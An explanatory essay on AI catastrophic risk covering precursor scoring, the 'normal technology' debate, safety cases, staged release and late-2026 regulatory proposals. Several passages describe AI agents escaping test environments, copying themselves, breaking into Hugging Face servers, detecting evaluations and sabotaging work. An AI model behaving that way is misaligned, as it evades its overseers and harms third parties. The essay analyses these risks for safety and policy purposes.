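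These scores can differ greatly from the harm done. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama caused almost no injuries but disabled much of the equipment for cooling the reactor. Workers kept the core safe with improvised repairs that one mistake could have undone. The NRC later put the chance of core damage from another such fire at 39 per cent, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*.

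Precursors are also common enough to study. In one ten-year review, the NRC counted 138, about 14 a year. The last significant one was in 2002, again at Davis-Besse, where several faults existed at once.

### Scoring an AI near miss

The same method would work for some AI failures. Suppose the invented AI that balances load on a power grid issues an order that would overload a main line. The software check misses the error, but an operator cancels the order just in time. The harm to avoid is a national blackout, which would have required three other things to go wrong. The table gives invented chances for each in three circumstances.

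| What else would have to go wrong | Mild day | Heatwave | Heatwave, shared software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator misses the order | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Other lines can't carry the extra load | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| The system that isolates the region fails | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance of a national blackout | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 40 |

In the last column, the isolating system relies on the same faulty forecast as the AI, so it will probably fail for the same reason. An incident database would record all three cases as near misses with no harm, even though their scores differ by a factor of 250 and only the third should make the owner stop using the AI that evening.

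Scores can also be added together to estimate how often to expect a catastrophe, without waiting for one. If the grid has 20 near misses a year, each scored at 1 in 10,000, its owner should expect a national blackout about once in 500 years.

Suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment and staff shut it down within a day. To cause a global catastrophe, it would also have had to go unnoticed by staff, copy itself to outside computers, and then gain the means to do enormous harm before anyone stopped it. Drills could measure how often staff miss an escaped agent, and security tests could measure how often an agent succeeds in copying itself. Suppose both chances are 1 in 10. No comparable test exists for the last step. If its chance is also 1 in 10, the event scores 1 in 1,000 and would be a significant precursor by the nuclear standard. If its chance is one in a million, the event scores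 1 in 100 million, which is too low to count as a precursor at all.

So the method doesn't settle whether everyday failures foreshadow catastrophes, but it shows that the disagreement is about the last step. People who disagree about that step can still agree on precautions, because making each of the first two safeguards ten times more reliable would lower the score a hundredfold, whatever the third number is. But drills with today's agents measure only how well the safeguards work against today's agents. A more capable agent might evade both safeguards, which is what people who expect a discontinuity fear.

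AI developers are a long way from using such scores. Mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Precursor scoring also needs a risk model, which may be harder to keep current for an AI product because it changes much faster than a nuclear plant.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for continuity is *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change society a great deal, but over decades, because new methods have to become products that people and organisations then have to adopt. They think adoption is slowest where errors have serious consequences, which gives institutions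 time to learn from small failures. They also think people can keep control of AI without a technical breakthrough, through familiar means such as auditing, monitoring and limits on access.

For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

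The main reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, came the same year from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to improve itself rapidly within about ten years. It first disputes the claim that adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that most of about 50 programs for predicting people's behaviour still used decades-old statistics, and they had cited Epic's sepsis model as an example of why institutions are cautious. The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users set the pace rather than the most careful. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. It also points to Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025.

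The sepsis model is an awkward example for Narayanan and Kapoor because many hospitals adopted it without waiting for an independent check, even though hospitals are among the most heavily regulated places that use AI.

The two sides disagree less about control than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and restricted access are useful while AI systems are roughly as capable as people, but doubts that these measures will work against much more capable systems. It compares the problem to espionage. A company can protect itself from ordinary criminals with good passwords, but an intelligence agency also has to make sure that its own agents are loyal, because no security rule will stop a skilled and determined insider forever.

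They also disagree about what to do with risks that nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research could show that it is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but more observations ruled that out. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to settle how large the risk is. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, like the asteroid.

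The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters can't measure the risk of nuclear war either. In one exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. The Project adds that in early 2020 many people also dismissed a global pandemic as speculative. The asteroid example supports a middle position, since astronomers kept measuring it even though the risk might have been zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also want reducing uncertainty to be a main goal of policy, so the practical dispute is mostly about how much to restrict AI in the meantime.

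### The system-safety critique

Another group of critics comes from safety engineering and the study of technology in society. Roel Dobbe, a researcher in the Netherlands, argued in 2022 that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines around an AI system, as Leveson had argued about older technology. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objected in 2023 that AI developers often use "safety" to mean that a model shares human values. Engineers use the word to mean preventing harm in a stated setting, so nobody can call a model safe without saying where and how people will use it.

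The critics also say that work on catastrophes neglects people whom AI already harms. In 2024 Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that concern about AI helping to make biological or nuclear weapons had drawn attention away from AI's existing military uses in surveillance and targeting. In 2022 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that many deployed AI systems don't work, while people who worry about losing control of AI assume that it works very well. Their description still fits many products, but it is a weaker objection to worries about the most capable agents, hundreds of which broke into another company's servers in 2026.

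The complaint about engineering has had some effect. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses Leveson's accident model and hazard analysis to look for the causes of a loss of control over AI. The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which shares its title with one of Leveson's books, treats loss of control as a gradual process that weakens one safeguard after another. If that is right, engineers could watch for it as they watch for corrosion in a pipe. In a treacherous turn, however, every safeguard would appear sound until the end.

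Researchers on catastrophic risk have a strong argument against waiting for accident data. Aviation became safe because people investigated crashes, but Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so the precautions have to come first. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 essay on public debate about risk, states the general principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The essay argues against a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

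Nuclear regulators study even events with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage. But studying a risk places little burden on anyone, and a chance large enough to justify study does not justify every precaution. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan propose that more burdensome measures should need stronger reasons. They would ask for stronger reasons when a measure anticipates harm that hasn't occurred, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. This is sensible for most technologies, but it fits less well where the harm would be permanent, because stronger evidence may then arrive too late to use.

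The system-safety critics don't recommend waiting for accidents. Leveson's hazard analysis, for example, requires no accident record. They disagree with catastrophic-risk researchers mainly about which hazards to analyse first and whether to start from the model or from the setting where people use it.

### What the events of 2026 changed

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe in unusual detail how their views have changed. They admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, before wide release. They also admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking. Earlier in the year, they had noted that attackers don't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt a technology.

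These are substantial concessions. The original argument relied mainly on the delay between invention and adoption to provide time, and that delay offers no protection from a system that does harm while its developer is testing it.

They argue that the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. OpenAI's agents misbehaved publicly when they were still far from able to do serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. The reaction was fierce even though the harm was small. They add that known control methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents will need new research. They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

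The incidents are good evidence that some dangerous behaviour appears early and in a clumsy form. They can't show that all of it does, because an agent that hid its behaviour well would be missing from the record. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended, which suggests it would be slow to notice a more careful agent.

Most other people seem to have read the events as confirming what they already thought. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers largely saw a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly, while security specialists saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) takes the security view and argues that standards several years old would have prevented the failures. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) warns that hype about rogue AI leads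 regulators to the wrong remedies. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) adds that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions may end up supplying the company's defence.

That last warning is useful, and the system-safety critics would recognise it. Still, a manager's negligence and a model's bad tendencies can both contribute to the same failure, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

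### Do the two concerns compete?

The *Nature* editorial assumed that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about existential risk from AI, each with a short opening text. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different effects of AI.

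As expected, the stories about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ratings of those harms would fall. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed those ratings, on a ten-point scale.

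| Rating of immediate harms | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How likely they are | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much impact they would have | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The drop of 0.42 fits the distraction hypothesis. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After correction for the number of tests, the drop narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (a p-value of 0.051 against 0.05), and it disappeared in a larger, later study. Participants in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

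This is fairly good evidence that a few headlines don't make people care less about present harm. We can infer little from it about other kinds of competition, because the participants read the headlines once and could rate both problems as serious without giving anything up. A legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money, so they may have to choose between the problems even though the public doesn't. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes says only that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

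Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern about AI rises when messages deal with matters closer to daily life, such as jobs, relationships and mental health.

AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as bias and injustice, and AI safety researchers mostly ignore each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. A language model scored how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two.

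| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Little or no engagement | 95.4% |
| Places the two side by side without joining them | 72 |
| Tries to connect their problems | 59 |
| Rejects the other field's approach | 32 |

Open hostility between the fields was rare, appearing in 1.48 per cent of ethics papers and 0.34 per cent of safety papers. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

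Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say the first group deliberately refuses to engage, which is probably an overstatement. Someone who writes about bias in hiring software may have no reason to mention runaway AI. The scores are also uncertain. The researchers checked a sample, and their initial agreement was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, a procedure that tends to increase agreement. The papers date from July 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether the events of 2026 brought the fields closer.

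Safety and ethics researchers both study distribution shift, misleading benchmarks, models that nobody can explain, and weak regulation, but they approach these problems differently. When the data change, safety researchers ask whether the system still works, and ethics researchers ask whether it still treats people fairly. A hospital whose patient population has changed needs to know both, and could use the same test data to find out. Yet none of the 59 papers aimed at connecting the fields addressed robustness to attacks and other disturbances, while about a fifth of the papers that stayed within one field did.

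## What must be shown before a high-stakes system is deployed?

Hospitals, regulators and AI companies have to decide now which systems to use, although researchers don't yet agree on how everyday failures relate to catastrophes. In nuclear power and several other industries, anyone who wants to run a dangerous system must first write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

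### A safety case for a triage model

Suppose a hospital wants a model to sort adults who arrive at its emergency department into those who need a doctor at once and those who can wait. A nurse sees the model's suggestion and makes the decision. The department treats 40,000 adults a year. With nurses working alone, about four of them a year come to serious harm because a nurse wrongly told them to wait. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

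The developer's top claim might be that the model, when used with nurse review for adults at this hospital, will lead to no more than four such injuries a year. A claim that the model is "safe" would be too vague to test. The developer then breaks the top claim into smaller ones, and a reviewer looks for reasons to doubt each one.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly tells 1 patient in 500 to wait | Its suggestions for 20,000 past patients, compared with what happened to them | The records show whom doctors recognised as ill, and may miss others |
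| Nurses miss 1 in 5 of these errors | A trial with 50 planted errors, of which nurses missed 10 | Nurses may check less carefully after months of good suggestions |
| 1 in 10 of the missed patients comes to serious harm before a recheck | Waiting-room records | Rechecks may slip on crowded nights |
| The hospital will notice if any of this changes | Monthly audits and a manager who can switch the model off | The vendor may update the model without telling anyone |

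The expected number of injuries a year is

$$40{,}000 \times \frac{1}{500} \times \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{10} = 1.6$$

which is well below four, though it leaves out patients whom a nurse sends to wait against the model's correct advice. Fifty planted errors are a small sample, and the true miss rate could be as high as one in three. That would mean 2.7 injuries a year, so the claim would survive. It would fail if nurses missed more than half of the errors. All three groups of radiologists in the mammogram experiment did worse than that after wrong suggestions, so the hospital should keep planting errors after the trial ends.

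More than one estimate can also be wrong at the same time. If nurses missed two errors in five, the model would lead to 3.2 injuries a year. If instead a quarter of the missed patients came to harm, it would lead to four. Either change alone would stay within the limit, but a crowded department could easily cause both, and together they would lead to eight injuries a year, which is over the limit.

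### From reactors to language models

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Britain later required them for offshore oil platforms, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Other industries now use them for high-rise buildings, health care and cars that rely on machine learning. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence below. They update the safety case from the start of development until the system is retired, so a new version of the triage model would need a revised case.

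Two papers from 2024 helped to bring the method to the most capable AI models. In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues explained how companies and governments could use such documents in their decisions. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that a developer might make:

- The model isn't able to cause a catastrophe.
- It might be able to, but the safeguards around it would stop it.
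- It could get past the safeguards, but it is trustworthy enough not to.
- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

The argument from inability, that a system is not capable of causing serious harm, is the easiest to test but the first to fail as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards, so they had to rely on the argument that the safeguards would work.

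Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 is one of the fullest safety arguments published for a real model. In it, Anthropic assessed the risk that the model would sabotage people's work in ways that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and would struggle to carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. It called the risk very low but not negligible. The research organisation METR reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion, but not with all of the reasoning. Anthropic published the report about five months after releasing the model, so it could not have informed the public before deployment.

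### The danger of arguing for safety

A developer trying to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009 an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the Nimrod had flown for decades, and had missed the design flaws that probably caused the fire. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has used such examples to argue that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that supports what one already believes.

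Leveson's remedy is to look for ways the system could be dangerous, as her hazard analysis method does. Mylius describes how to build a safety case from the results of that analysis, so the developer has a list of hazards before anyone writes the argument. Other engineers record doubts in the safety case itself and require an answer to each. A developer can also state beforehand which test result would defeat a claim, or pay an independent team to challenge it.

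These remedies work only if someone is free to decide against deployment. A hospital can buy a different triage model or carry on without one, but an AI company that has spent billions of dollars on a model will find it much harder to accept that its argument has failed.

### Two deployments with the same expected loss

Suppose that one AI system, used in hundreds of hospitals, causes about 100 deaths a year, one at a time. Another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing an accident that kills 100 million people. The expected loss is 100 deaths a year for both. (The figures are again invented.)

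Only the hospitals can check their estimate, although an economist could reasonably treat the two systems alike because a death in a hospital matters as much as a death in a catastrophe. If the true figure were 1,000 deaths a year, the hospitals could find out within months and switch the system off. The other system would almost certainly have a perfect record after ten years, whether its yearly risk was one in a million or one in 100,000, so its operators would have no chance to correct a mistaken estimate before a catastrophe.

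The second estimate is also very sensitive to doubt about the reasoning behind it. Suppose its authors are 99 per cent sure that the chance is one in a million, but allow a 1 per cent chance that they have overlooked something and it is really one in 1,000. The average chance is then

$$0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.000011$$

and the expected loss rises from 100 deaths a year to about 1,100. Most of the expected loss now comes from the possibility that the safety case is wrong.

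Regulators in older industries set limits on the risk they will tolerate. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive put the limit for a member of the public at a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year and called a chance below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The triage example's 1.6 serious injuries in 40,000 visits would fall into this middle range even if every one were a death. The hospital would then have to add a cheap extra check if one were available, even though the model already met its target.

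For accidents that kill many people at once, the same document suggests that an event with 50 or more deaths should have a yearly chance below 1 in 5,000. If the tolerable chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths $N$, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{5{,}000} \times \frac{50}{N}$$

For 100 million deaths, this gives a limit of one in 10 billion a year, so the risk from the system in the example would be 10,000 times the limit. Dutch regulators have used a stricter rule, under which an accident ten times as deadly must be 100 times rarer.

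These rules were not written for global catastrophes, and nobody could show that an AI system met them. By the rule of three, showing it from operating history would take 30 billion years without a failure. An engineer could instead multiply the failure rates of several safeguards, but if one cause can make them fail together, the result could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. A reviewer should be more suspicious of a safety case that gives such a precise probability, whether the figure is reassuring or alarming.

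### Releasing in stages

A developer can also limit the harm from mistakes in the safety case by deploying a system gradually. The triage model could first run without anyone acting on its suggestions, then be used in one hospital, and later in more. If it had a hidden fault that seriously harmed one patient in 2,000, a hospital with 110 patients a day would have about one such injury every 18 days. If 500 such hospitals adopted the model on the same day, the fault would injure about 27 patients a day until someone found the cause.

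Staged release works when the harm grows with the number of users and the developer can withdraw the system. It offers much less protection against a model that could escape human control, because one copy in one company might be enough to cause the harm. It also fails if the developer publishes the model's weights, since nobody can recall them.

Delaying deployment also has risks. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described in 2022 what he called the deployment problem. A cautious developer who delays a powerful system may lose ground to a careless one, but if every developer hurries for this reason, they all take more risk.

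A small calculation shows what the argument for hurrying requires. Suppose a careful company's new system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster if released today and 0.5 per cent after six months of further work. A careless rival will soon release a system with a 5 per cent chance. If the careful company waits, the total risk is about 5.5 per cent. If it releases now, the total is about

$$2 + 5 \times (1 - q) \text{ per cent}$$

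where $q$ is the chance that its release stops the rival's. Releasing early reduces the risk only if $q$ is more than 30 per cent. It isn't enough that the rival is worse. The careful company must also have a good chance of preventing the rival's release, perhaps by providing a defence or persuading governments to act, and companies seldom explain how they would do this. Each of them may also believe that it is the careful one.

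Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom". He proposes a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that rivals then copy the speed as well as the precautions, which is not worth it if the precautions are inadequate. Neither side can easily prove its case, because nobody knows how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic.

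### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act classifies emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Before selling such a system, a provider must identify and reduce its risks, check that the training data suit the purpose, and test its accuracy and its resistance to errors and attacks. The provider must also keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. The Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but sets no numerical limit. For most of the uses it lists, providers assess their own compliance, although a triage tool that counts as a medical device may also need approval from an outside body.

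The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The European Commission has proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On that timetable, vendors of triage models would not have to meet the duties yet. A hospital choosing a model now can still ask the vendor for the same documents.

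Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have different duties, which have been in force since August 2025. They must test the models, reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

Much of the detail comes from the companies themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents typically contain "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards before releasing it. The company can therefore test for an ability instead of estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But the test may miss the ability, especially if the model detects that it is being tested.

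Most of these commitments are voluntary. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose most of the thresholds. A company under pressure can therefore rewrite its framework. A hospital that set its own limit for triage injuries could also change it, but the injuries would still appear in its records.

### The proposals of November 2026

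On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed laws that would take some of these decisions away from the companies. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) calls this close to "a license to train".

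Amodei also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the abilities of future models. This would give people time to find a fault before the model could pass it on to later models. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

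Anthropic has taken some smaller steps voluntarily. It has delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

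The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate what these steps would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median results:

| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated |
| 60–90 day wait for every new model | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated |

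The pretraining delay has such a small effect because the company's other research continues. These numbers are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the smallest is slightly too low. They still suggest that a short wait for every model would have a larger effect than one longer interruption. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

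To slow AI development more generally, Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability unless their safety and security have improved to match. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to a similar plan, in which a company must stop if outside auditors reject its safety case. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would have to rely on judgement while the company pressed them to approve. Westover also objects that the plan would slow development only once the danger was close.

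Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to check because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a model. But it slows careful and careless developers equally, whereas Amodei's thresholds would reward a company for making its models safer. The choice depends on how much one trusts the tests, and the break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to trust them less.

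On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that this amounts to having no limits.

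Any such agreement needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at each of $n$ places in a text, its perplexity is

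$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. The measure is simple and hard to dispute once companies agree on a test text. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly improve through techniques applied after pretraining, such as refinement for particular tasks. These techniques can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity could miss the abilities that matter most.

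The two plans also differ on enforcement. Amodei wants a government agency with the power to stop a training run, while Parekh notes that OpenAI's plan has no role for government and no means of enforcement. An agreement without enforcement does not solve the deployment problem, since a company could gain by breaking the agreement. OpenAI has nevertheless acted on its own before. It disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September.

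### Internal models and regulatory capture

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause keeps the models away from criminals, but Anthropic's staff can still use them. An internal model can still malfunction, and thieves can still copy it, which is why, according to Parekh, Amodei wants risk assessments to cover internal use. The experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had never been on sale. A pause on release therefore reduces the risk of misuse more than the risk of losing control of a model. It could even increase the risk of losing control if the company used the time to let its models do more of its research.

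Critics of Amodei's plan suspect that it would benefit Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, which large companies can use to impose costs that smaller rivals can't afford. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticised Amodei's September essay from the opposite direction, arguing that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself and that outside monitors achieve little unless the government can impose serious penalties.

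The November plan partly answers Karpf, because it would let the government block Anthropic's own models. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed the rules. These terms of the plan fit poorly with the charge of regulatory capture, because a company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite.

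The charge still has some force. A threshold that stops the next model could protect companies already selling powerful models, and a rival catching up might have to pass tests that the leaders helped design. Westover fears another kind of capture, in which companies carry on as before with an auditor's approval. Legislators could reduce both dangers by applying the tests to existing models as well as new ones, and by paying auditors from public funds so that their income doesn't depend on the companies they examine.
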